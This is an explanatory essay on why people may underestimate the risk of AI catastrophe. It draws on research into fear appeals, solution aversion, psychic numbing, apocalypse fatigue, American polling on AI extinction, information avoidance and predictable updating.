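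Expert forecasts of AI timing vary enough that anyone who wants a distant date can find support for one. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds almost the same, the date was 2116, 69 years later. Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking where evidence was unclear, as it is here.

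Even so, an ordinary belief about timing is the better explanation unless other evidence counts against it. Bengio gave up his long timeline when the evidence changed, which suggests he hadn't chosen it for comfort. It may still have helped him avoid thinking about the danger.

A forecast date that keeps moving later would be more suspicious. Suppose someone said in 2016 that human-level AI was 40 years away and says the same in 2026. She has moved her forecast from 2056 to 2066 during a decade of rapid progress. She may have learned of obstacles since 2016, and if so, she should be able to name them.

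## When frightening warnings lower perceived risk

Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that a very frightening warning can make people take a danger less seriously. In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school students talks about tooth decay, and the most alarming talk did the least to change how the students looked after their teeth. *Appeal to fear in health care*, an article on health campaigns, lists the defensive reactions they described. Some listeners avoid thinking about the topic, or turn against the speaker and reject the arguments. Others forget the message, lose interest in it, or deny or minimize the threat. Someone who forgets a warning about AI may keep her earlier estimate of the risk, but if she minimizes the threat, her estimate will fall.

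### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the best-known explanation of these failures, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect her. If the threat seems small, she ignores the message. If it seems large, she becomes afraid and considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she can take it.

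If someone frightened by a warning thinks she can act effectively, she controls the danger, for example by giving up smoking. If she feels helpless, she controls her fear instead. She may put the warning out of her mind, decide that the speaker is manipulating her, or tell herself that the danger is exaggerated. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary for people who design health messages, concludes that a scary message can backfire if it doesn't explain how to reduce the risk.

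Most people can do very little about AI, so the model predicts that many of them will control their fear. Hubinger's warning, for example, included no recommended action. Suppose a nurse and an engineer both put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and reading the warning raises both estimates to 10%. The engineer applies for a job in safety research and stays at 10%. The nurse can't think of anything to do, finds the thought of catastrophe unbearable and settles on 1%.

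On this account, the nurse must have taken the threat seriously before she played it down. Another reader might also say 1% because he never found the warning plausible. Under the model, he would ignore the warning.

Helplessness also doesn't have to lower the nurse's estimate. She could keep it at 10% and avoid the subject, as people in Bygdaby did with global warming. Or she could decide that Hubinger was advertising his employer's product, as many people did in September 2026, though they could have distrusted a company about to sell shares without being frightened.

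### Bad news about oneself

The clearest experimental evidence that being threatened by something can make people judge it less serious comes from a 1986 study. John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle gave students a saliva test for a made-up enzyme deficiency and decided at random who would test positive. Students told they had the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than students told they didn't.

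Shepperd and colleagues also used an invented enzyme deficiency, and their students expected the worst when they believed it was severe. The findings are compatible because Shepperd's students were still waiting for a result and Jemmott's already had one. People may brace for bad news while they wait and play it down afterwards. A warning about AI doesn't match either stage exactly, since it gives people a reason to worry but no result.

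Jemmott and colleagues directly measured how serious students judged the deficiency to be, and few later studies of warnings included a similar measure. But fear isn't the only possible reason for the difference. A student who tests positive and feels well has some evidence that the deficiency is harmless. She also has more reason to doubt her result than a student who tests negative. If one student in five has the deficiency and the test is right 80% of the time, a positive result is correct only half the time, while a negative result is correct 94% of the time.

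In a 1992 experiment, Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken had women read a report linking caffeine to a breast disease. Coffee drinkers were less likely than other women to believe in the link. They read the alarming passages as thoroughly as the others did, but were more critical of the evidence for the link and less critical of the evidence against it. This kind of biased scrutiny is one possible sign of avoidance.

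Coffee drinkers may be sceptical because they know more about coffee, or have drunk it for years without harm. An earlier experiment by Ziva Kunda (1987) helps answer this objection. Participants read in an article that caffeine was dangerous only to women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little, but there was no such difference among men. When participants read instead that the health risk was mild, the difference among women disappeared. If experience with coffee had caused the scepticism, men who drank a lot of it should have been sceptical as well.

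These women could have drunk less coffee, so people can become defensive even when they are able to act, perhaps because acting would mean giving up something they enjoy. In the AI case, the engineer resembles the coffee drinkers more than the nurse does. The engineer may have to give up her career if the warning is right, and she knows enough to find faults in the argument.

### Dire messages and a just world

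The best-known evidence that alarm about climate change can backfire is *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They proposed that dire predictions threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting the predictions. In their first experiment, students read an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one.

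The second experiment had 45 participants from 15 American cities. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* explains that half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled sentences implying that justice often won't prevail. All the participants watched alarming videos about global warming. Scepticism was 29% higher in the group given the reassuring sentences.

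Human extinction would be extremely unjust, since it would kill infants along with the people who built the AI. If Feinberg and Willer are right, people who strongly believe in a just world should be especially likely to reject the possibility. But their groups of about 22 people gave a reasonable chance of detecting only a large effect, around d = 0.86. Both researchers have since acknowledged the problem. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and planned new ones with 6,860 people.

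Voelkel, Ashokkumar and a large team that included Feinberg and Willer later published *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026). They first ran five replications, which found limited evidence for three well-known strategies. They then tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. Given such small effects, a 29% difference after a word puzzle is hard to believe.

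In other recent tests, adding alarm neither helped nor backfired. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared two messages among 10,527 people. One said that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The two messages were equally effective. FORRT's *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* lists a 2018 experiment in which frightening or funny climate messages affected perceived risk and intentions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same materials, they didn't find these main effects again.

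### How most people respond

In health research, frightening messages usually work. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that fear appeals, which try to persuade people by describing harm, improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of d = 0.29. An effect of that size puts the average recipient above about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do, but they helped even without this advice. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

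This is a problem for Witte's model, which predicts that a strong threat without a remedy makes people reject the message. It is weaker evidence about minimization, because someone can decide to get vaccinated without changing her mind about how likely the disease is. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Mike Allen bears more directly on minimization. *Misinformation lingers in memory* reports its findings that fear appeals made health threats seem more severe, and that they changed behaviour at least when people believed they could protect themselves.

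Some psychologists still argue that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes. The dispute is hard to settle partly because researchers seldom measure what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

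The largest climate experiment, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), measured belief and behaviour in the same people. It tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One "doom and gloom" message described the consequences of climate change and was designed to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage.

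| Outcome | Measure | Effect of the frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Agreement, from 0 to 100, with four statements, such as that climate change seriously threatens humanity | No fall on average |
| Policy support | Agreement, from 0 to 100, with nine statements, such as support for higher carbon taxes | No fall on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief in climate change |
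| Sharing | Willingness to share climate information on social media | 12.1% more sharing, the largest gain of the 11 |
| Effort | Up to eight pages of a tedious number task, each of which paid for a tree | Fewer pages completed |

Belief is the closest of these outcomes to a judgment about how serious the threat is. It averaged about 86 out of 100 to begin with, so it had much more room to fall than to rise. If frightened people commonly responded by playing down the threat, belief should have fallen.

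The frightening message did reduce effort. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that it may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they didn't measure helplessness. The message was also one of the slowest to complete, so people may have had less patience left for the number task. Even if helplessness was the cause, people seem to have done less without coming to think the danger was smaller.

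The fall in policy support among doubters is harder to interpret. They may have been defending themselves against fear or resenting what they saw as propaganda.

An average can also hide a minority who minimize. Suppose 100 people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and then read a warning. If 80 of them move to 9% and the other 20 are so frightened that they retreat to 1%, the average rises to

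0.80 × 9% + 0.20 × 1% = 7.4%.

A warning can appear to work on average even if some people respond by minimizing the risk. The climate and health results therefore suggest that minimization isn't the usual response, but they can't rule out that some people respond that way.

### Disliking the remedy

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this in four studies. In one experiment, Republicans read a scientific statement about rising temperatures along with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of them agreed with the statement's forecast of how much temperatures would rise, compared with 55% when the remedy was free-market technology.

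The pattern extends beyond conservatives and climate change. In their fourth study, Campbell and Kay found that supporters of gun control were more sceptical about violent crime when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

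Solution aversion could lower someone's p(doom) even if they don't fear AI. An investor who hates the idea of a government pause on AI development might say 1% because a higher figure would seem to justify Sanders's bill. His estimate may well be too low, but this isn't defensive minimization, because he isn't trying to escape a frightening thought about extinction. Policy preferences could also raise estimates. Someone who already wants to restrain technology companies may welcome evidence that their products could kill everyone.

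Solution aversion could instead explain some of the evidence for defensive minimization. Liberman and Chaiken's coffee drinkers may have disliked the thought of giving up coffee more than they feared the disease. Feinberg and Willer's hopeful article differed from the dire one in tone, but it also offered solutions, which readers may have found more attractive than the ones they usually associate with climate change.

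Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by describing the same AI danger to everyone and varying only the remedy. Solution aversion predicts that the investor's estimate will rise if the remedy is private funding for safety research instead of a pause. Witte's model predicts that it will rise only if the new remedy makes him feel that someone can prevent the catastrophe, whatever he thinks of the politics. Wording alone may not create that feeling. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate Report”* reports only limited experimental evidence that language about what people can do makes readers feel more in control.

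### Warnings about AI

A 2025 University of Zurich study by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi comes closest to testing whether warnings about AI backfire. Across three online experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, as warnings ordinarily do, and left them just as worried about immediate harms. But headlines are mild and may not have frightened anyone enough to provoke a defensive response.

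*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is more discouraging for campaigners, because messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people. In October 2025, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested 18 messages on six themes with Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw a different set of four messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

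The method measures only preferences between messages. Someone who finds a message about jobs more compelling than one about extinction may still be more willing to act after reading the extinction message than if she had read nothing. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't ask how likely participants thought extinction was, either before or after reading, so their results can't show that anyone's estimate fell.

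*From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that one of its explanations, avoidance of thoughts about death, is inferred from research on other subjects, without direct evidence involving AI. Some of the paper's own results fit this explanation poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better than those about existential risk. Messages about children did very well, although focus group participants connected that theme with teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The paper also cites research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic AI risks unlikely, which fits the simpler explanation that people worry more about risks they consider more likely.

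Neither AI study varied whether participants thought they could do anything about the danger, so Witte's prediction about people who feel helpless remains untested for AI.

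## Numbing and fatigue after long exposure to warnings

In most experiments on warnings, people read or watch something alarming once. But people who follow news about AI have heard such warnings for years, and the repetition itself could affect them. Writers often conflate three ideas about its effects. Psychic numbing is a loss of feeling in the face of a threat or loss too large or too constant to respond to. A limited capacity for worry would mean that people who worry more about one thing worry less about others. Apocalypse fatigue is the claim that repeated alarms make people stop paying attention. Of these, only apocalypse fatigue directly predicts a lower p(doom).

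### Feeling less about more deaths

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from his 1962 interviews with survivors of the Hiroshima bomb, which he described in *Death in Life* (1968). Many recalled that they soon stopped feeling anything, although they could see the dead and dying around them and understood what they saw. Lifton thought this had protected them from an unbearable experience. He later argued that people living under the threat of nuclear war become numb too.

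Numbing in this sense means feeling less about a risk while still thinking it equally likely. A numb person could sincerely put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and feel no distress, so she would not need a lower figure to relieve it. The affect heuristic, the tendency to judge risks by how they feel, might still lower her estimate.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term for people's weak response to mass death. In his account, each additional death adds less feeling than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Eight billion deaths are 800 times as many as ten million, but they would feel only

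√800 ≈ 28

times as bad. How likely either event is doesn't enter into the calculation.

In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people considered sending clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They were more willing to help when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They may have been responding to proportions, since 4,500 is 41% of the smaller camp and under 2% of the larger one. If so, the finding doesn't easily apply to extinction, which would kill 100% of people.

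Slovic's best-known evidence comes from a 2007 paper with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein. They paid participants $5 and invited them to give some of it to a charity. In one experiment, people gave $2.38 on average after reading about a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both. Later research found much smaller effects. A 2016 meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley put the average advantage of a single identified victim at a tiny r = 0.05. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated one of the 2007 experiments with about 1,000 people, they found practically no difference.

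Even if the original results had held up, they would be weak evidence about how people estimate p(doom). The victims were already in need, so participants didn't have to judge how likely the harm was, and they read each appeal only once.

### Is there a limit to worry?

In 1991, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people cope with losses using limited emotional resources that recover over time. This would explain why people prefer not to get two pieces of bad news on the same day. Elke Weber applied the idea to climate change in 2006, using the phrase "finite pool of worry". She described Argentine farmers who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics, although the climate risk hadn't changed.

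On this view, a woman who starts worrying about paying her rent has less capacity to worry about AI, and she may also think about it less often. But she has no reason to consider a catastrophe less likely, so if an interviewer asked for her estimate, it should be the same as before.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the idea, because it suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Weber then worked on a larger study, led by Matthew Sisco and published in 2023, that used surveys and Twitter posts. It found that people paid less attention to climate change when they were paying more to the virus, but that those who worried more about the virus also tended to worry more about the climate.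 Attention therefore seems to be more limited than worry. The correlation between the two worries may exist simply because some people worry more in general, but that can't explain why concern about the climate held up in Evensen's survey.

There are similar signs with AI. In the University of Zurich experiments, headlines about catastrophic risks didn't make people less worried about immediate harms. For *AI* (2026), YouGov surveyed 1,099 Americans that spring and asked each about ten possible harms from a list of 15, such as deepfakes, propaganda and lost privacy. On average, respondents were "very concerned" about roughly half of the harms they saw, but only 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race. The simpler explanation is that people consider deepfakes more likely than extinction, though worrying about nearer harms might have left them less able to worry about extinction.

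### Tired of the apocalypse

Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, two American writers on the environment, popularized the term "apocalypse fatigue" in a 2009 essay. They argued that years of dire warnings had helped turn the public away from the problem of climate change. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming had fallen from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Because these polls measured belief, the same effect with AI would lower people's estimates of the risk as well as their attention to it.

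But a recession had deepened sharply in the meantime, which may have changed how people felt about costly climate policies. By October 2012 the share was back up to 67%, and fatigue can't easily explain that recovery, because the warnings had continued.

Repeated warnings can also lower an estimate for a good reason. In November 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI would prevent people from living normally within a year at about 20%, according to Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Suppose someone issued a warning like this every year, and three years passed quietly. A listener who had at first trusted him and a rival who said 1% equally should now favour the rival by

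(0.99 / 0.80)³ ≈ 1.9 to 1.

She may sound weary of the subject, but she has learned something from the forecasts.

People do tire of news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, which covered dozens of countries, 40% said they sometimes or often avoided it, up from 29% in 2017. Their reasons included its effect on their mood and feeling worn out by the amount of it. This is evidence of reduced attention, but someone who stops reading about AI may keep the estimate she had when she stopped. The public also did not ignore the warnings of September 2026, though a viral resignation post is not a typical warning.

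### What Americans tell pollsters about extinction

If long exposure to warnings makes people give lower estimates, the effect should appear in opinion polls, but poll results depend heavily on the question. In 2025, YouGov asked about extinction in two different ways, once in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and once in a poll for Yahoo (YouGov, 2025). The magazine The Argument asked again the following spring (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Two more polls followed Coxon's resignation, one for POLITICO (reported in SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026) and one by the Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

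| Date | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | YouGov | Which things, up to three, are most likely to cause human extinction? | 16% chose robots or AI |
| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| September 2026 | POLITICO | How great is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
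| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

These figures can't show a trend because each poll measured something different, so the drop from 53% to 27% can't be read as fatigue, or the jump to 73% as panic. "Destroy humanity" can mean less than extinction. A person could call a 5% chance of extinction a moderate risk and be very concerned about it without thinking it likely. SmarterArticles treats the POLITICO result as evidence that belief rose after the September warnings, but it gives no earlier result for the same question.

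Many of the answers may not reflect settled beliefs either. In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Yet 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24% must have given both answers.

A better test is to compare answers to the same question over time. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth, and their concern hardly changed over nearly three years of warnings. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November, in a poll of 1,989 people (YouGov, 2023), and 45% in the spring of 2026.

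The share who were not concerned fell from 47% to 38% between the last two polls, while the share who weren't sure rose from 11% to 18%. Fatigue should have made the unconcerned group larger. Some of this shift may come from the order of the questions, because the 2026 question followed many others about AI, including the list of 15 harms.

The September 2026 warnings also had little effect on answers to a question that Quinnipiac had asked before. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. At the end of September, the figure was 53%.

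The overall figures combine different trends among liberals and conservatives. Between 2023 and the late summer of 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44% (YouGov, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). Differences in trust seem a likelier cause than conservatives alone growing tired of the warnings. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals and unconvincing to conservatives.

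These polls measure worry rather than estimated probability. A commenter in the forum thread *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, about the 2023 poll, points out that YouGov's question is ambiguous, because people may answer according to how bad extinction would be or also consider how likely they think it is. Someone whose estimate had fallen from 10% to 2% could still call herself "somewhat concerned". The polls show no sign that estimates have fallen, but they would miss some declines.

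### High concern and ordinary life

People's behaviour fits the idea of numbing better than their answers fit the idea of fatigue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction. More than nine in ten of that group (25% of all voters polled) did not rank AI among their two most important issues. AI use has also spread. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have tried at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

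SmarterArticles describes a march in February 2026, when about 300 people walked past AI companies' offices in London in what the organizers called the largest protest yet about AI safety. The essay also notes that AI was missing from a Gallup survey of Americans' worries that March, but AI wasn't among the 16 subjects Gallup asked people to rate, so its absence doesn't show how much they worried about it.

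Some of this behaviour has an ordinary explanation. One person's decision to stop using a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent extinction, and a voter may reasonably rank health care and prices above a danger she can't influence. In other cases, people may be in implicatory denial. People also support precautions when doing so takes no effort. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. This support may not come from fear of extinction, because Engagious found that people supported its proposed AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

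Some evidence suggests that people can be concerned about extinction without feeling very afraid. In YouGov's spring survey, 45% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but only 23% chose "scared" when asked to pick all the words that described their feelings about advances in AI. So at least 22% of respondents, or about half of the concerned group, were concerned about extinction but didn't call themselves scared. Some may have thought that "concerned", which was also on the list, described them better.

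To show that these people had gone numb, a researcher would need evidence that they used to feel more. The available trend is toward more concern. According to SmarterArticles, the share of Americans who told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Familiarity doesn't seem to have calmed people either. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future.

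Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Wiggins likewise expects feelings to change only after something like a long power cut or a serious data breach. On both accounts, people respond weakly because they haven't yet felt the danger, so they had no fear for repeated warnings to wear down.

AI safety researchers have had the longest exposure to these warnings, and many of them still give high estimates. Wennerberg is puzzled by how calmly they do it. He thinks that Hubinger reported his 10% like a "fun little factoid", and suspects that such researchers have trained themselves out of the normal reaction. If so, they would be a good example of numbing, because they feel little despite their high estimates. But a calm post is weak evidence that its writer is calm, and Drake Thomas insisted that he and his colleagues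 were scared. Safety researchers also chose a career that suits people who take the danger seriously, so their high estimates don't rule out that repeated warnings lower some people's estimates.

Fatigue may therefore explain weak responses to a high estimate, but it is a poor explanation for low estimates in general. It could still explain some individual cases, such as a man who said 10% in 2023, says 1% now, and can give no reason except that he is sick of hearing about it. His lower estimate would be defensive minimization only if the warnings had frightened him before he grew tired of them.

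## Avoiding information that might raise the estimate

People may stop reading alarming news about AI because they are tired of it or because they are afraid of what they would learn. Economists call the second behavior information avoidance. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) applies the term only when a person knows that the information exists and either has free access to it or would turn it down even if it were free.

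The first condition excludes people who have never heard the case for AI catastrophe. The second excludes someone who would read a one-page summary but won't spend a month of evenings studying the case, perhaps because he has better uses for his time. Economists call this rational inattention. Golman and colleagues count people who stay ignorant for strategic reasons as avoiding information, but only refusals motivated by how the information might feel are relevant to defensive minimization.

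People might also turn down a free summary because they are bored, so the best experiments make refusal cost money. Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two types of herpes, and avoiding a result meant giving up $10. Someone who merely lacked interest would have taken the money, but 5% gave it up to avoid the result for the first type and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious.

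Often, though, only a minority of people who avoid information do so out of fear. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Of that group, 23% said they had been afraid of it, which is about 4% of everyone tested.

People can also avoid information after reading it, by not thinking about it, forgetting it, or finding fault with it, as Liberman and Chaiken's coffee drinkers did. In a 1967 experiment by Brock and Balloun, participants listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed the button more often to hear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than to hear one affirming it, and non-smokers did the opposite.

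### Investors who don't log in

The best-known field evidence comes from savings accounts. Investors hear on the news roughly how the stock market has done, but they have to log in to see how their own money has done. Karlsson, Loewenstein and Seppi (2009), in *The ostrich effect*, predicted that people would check their accounts less often after bad news. In Swedish pension accounts, each extra 1% rise in the market brought 120 to 140 more look-ups a day, compared with an average of just under 10,000. At the American investment company Vanguard, the same rise brought 18,000 to 23,000 more logins, compared with an average of about 417,000.

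In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) studied 100,000 Vanguard retirement accounts during 2007 and 2008. They chose investors who received no paper statements, so that logging in was the main way to check a balance. Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after a market fall. The drop was still about 8% after the researchers controlled for front-page stories, expected volatility and earlier returns, which suggests that newspapers writing more about rising markets was not the main cause. Investors who held only bonds logged in more when the stock market was down, so falling markets did not make everyone lose interest in their savings.

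The effect disappeared when the news was bad enough. After a one-day fall of more than about 3%, investors logged in more than after a flat day, and many checked their accounts during the crash of late 2008 even though they must have expected losses. A moderately gloomy story about AI might therefore put readers off while a shocking one attracts them, as Coxon's resignation did.

The term "ostrich effect" has changed meaning since Galai and Sade (2006) used it in *The "Ostrich Effect" and the Relationship between the Liquidity and the Yields*. They found that Israeli government bills paid more than bank deposits that were equally risky but harder to sell, and that the gap widened in uncertain times. They suggested that investors accepted lower returns on the deposits because they received less news about the deposits' value. Karlsson and colleagues acknowledge that they expanded the term.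 Sicherman and colleagues describe the older meaning as a general preference for late information, and their own as a preference that changes with the news.

A woman who never reads about AI may prefer not to know, or she may find the subject dull. If she enjoys reading about AI but stops when a headline suggests bad news, boredom is a poor explanation.

Even the changing kind of avoidance doesn't necessarily affect what people believe. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe–Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) distinguish the pain of learning bad news from the pain of thinking about bad news one already knows. Using brokerage records, they found that investors gave disproportionate attention to good news they already knew about their shares. An investor who avoids checking her account after a crash may know quite accurately how much she has lost and not want to look at it. Similarly, someone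 could avoid articles about AI and still think the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), measured both avoidance of testing and beliefs about risk among people at risk for Huntington's disease. This incurable brain disorder usually appears around the age of 40 and kills about 20 years later. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show for certain whether that person has inherited it, for a laboratory fee of $200 to $300.

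The study followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not taken the test when they joined. Over ten years, about 7% took it. At the start, 60% said that a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason they had not been tested. Only 20% said the same of the cost and 8% of the time it took. The result would have been useful even without a cure. People who knew they had the gene were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. Those who hadn't taken the test retired at the same rate as those who knew they didn't have the gene.

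Participants also estimated their probability of carrying the gene, and doctors examined them for early signs without telling them the results. Among people with few signs, whose real chance was about 50%, the average estimate was about 40%. Among those whose signs made the disease practically certain, the average was only 52%, and 11% said there was no chance.

People were more likely to take the test as their signs of disease got worse. Oster and colleagues reconcile this with fear-driven avoidance by using Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against the bad decisions it causes. The more likely someone is to have the disease, the more harm they risk by planning for a healthy old age. Some people also took the test after acknowledging their symptoms, when they could learn very little from it. By then they had no comforting belief left to lose, though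 they may also have needed proof for a disability claim.

Brain damage is a rival explanation for the extreme optimism. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages parts of the brain that people use to recognize their own impairments. Patients overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately. Some carriers show reduced awareness ten years or more before diagnosis. In the study by Oster and colleagues, people with the most visible signs were the most likely to see no risk at all. Brain damage would explain this, whereas under the economic model the share of people who see no risk should never rise as the disease becomes more likely.

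In their original paper, Oster and colleagues had considered the related possibility that the disease's mental symptoms had confused people. They thought this unlikely because people with fairly mild signs also failed to raise their estimates. But at the mildest level, where brain damage is least likely to matter, the gap was only about ten points. Some of that gap may have been justified, since people who reach middle age without symptoms are less likely to carry the gene. The study is therefore strong evidence that people will refuse a cheap and conclusive test, but weaker evidence that fear makes them much too optimistic.

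Refusing the test could not have produced the optimism by itself. A woman with a 50% risk stays at 50% if she refuses, while taking the test would move her to 0% or 100% with equal probability. If she says 40% without evidence, something else must have lowered her estimate, and refusing only lets her avoid a result that would make 40% impossible to believe.

### What refusing evidence does to an estimate

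The same reasoning applies to evidence that isn't conclusive. Consider a woman who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She has not studied the arguments, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that doing so would take her to 10%. If her beliefs are coherent, the possible results of studying must average out to her present figure. Calling her estimate in the other cases x,

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × x = 3%,

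which gives x = 1.25%. She must expect that if the arguments don't alarm her, they will reassure her. Refusing to read them leaves her at 3%, which is neither higher nor lower than where she should expect to end up on average.

She may feel, however, that if the arguments failed to persuade her she would just go on saying 3%. Her expected estimate after studying is then

0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 3% = 4.4%,

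and that is what she should say now. She doesn't have to read anything to discover this. Her 3% is too low by the standard of her own expectations, and by not reading she avoids the occasion on which she would have to correct it.

She can have coherent beliefs and still have a reason to avoid the arguments, even though they are four times as likely to reassure her as to alarm her. If her distress were proportional to her estimate, she would have no such reason. But if distress grows with the square of the estimate, it is 9 units at 3%, and after studying it would average 0.20 × 10² + 0.80 × 1.25², or about 21 units. She would be right to expect studying to make her feel worse on average, even though it would not raise her estimate on average.

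Avoiding information can also keep an estimate high, as when someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% won't read about progress in AI safety. If the unread evidence is reassuring, people who avoid it will have higher estimates than people who read it.

Selective reading is different because it can push an estimate down. Suppose the woman at 3% reads three reassuring articles, skips three equally good alarming ones, and treats each article she reads as favouring safety by 3 to 2. Her odds of catastrophe fall from 3:97 to (2/3)³ of that, a probability of about 0.9%. If she had read all six, she would still be at 3%. Her mistake is forgetting how she chose what to read. Brock and Balloun's smokers, who cleared the static from the speech they wanted to hear, risked the same mistake.

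### People who can foresee being more worried

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this kind of reasoning to AI in his May 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had noticed that people became much more worried whenever a new model impressed them, even if they had expected models to improve. He argues that if they could see the improvement coming, they should already have been worried.

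He states the limit as a rule. Nobody should think that there is more than a 1 in x chance that her probability will one day be x times as high. Someone at 1% should therefore give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. The rule bites hardest on very small figures. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, which leaves at most one chance in 10,000 of ever seeing evidence that would take him above 0.2%. (Thorstad also doubts that estimating the risk makes good methodological sense.)

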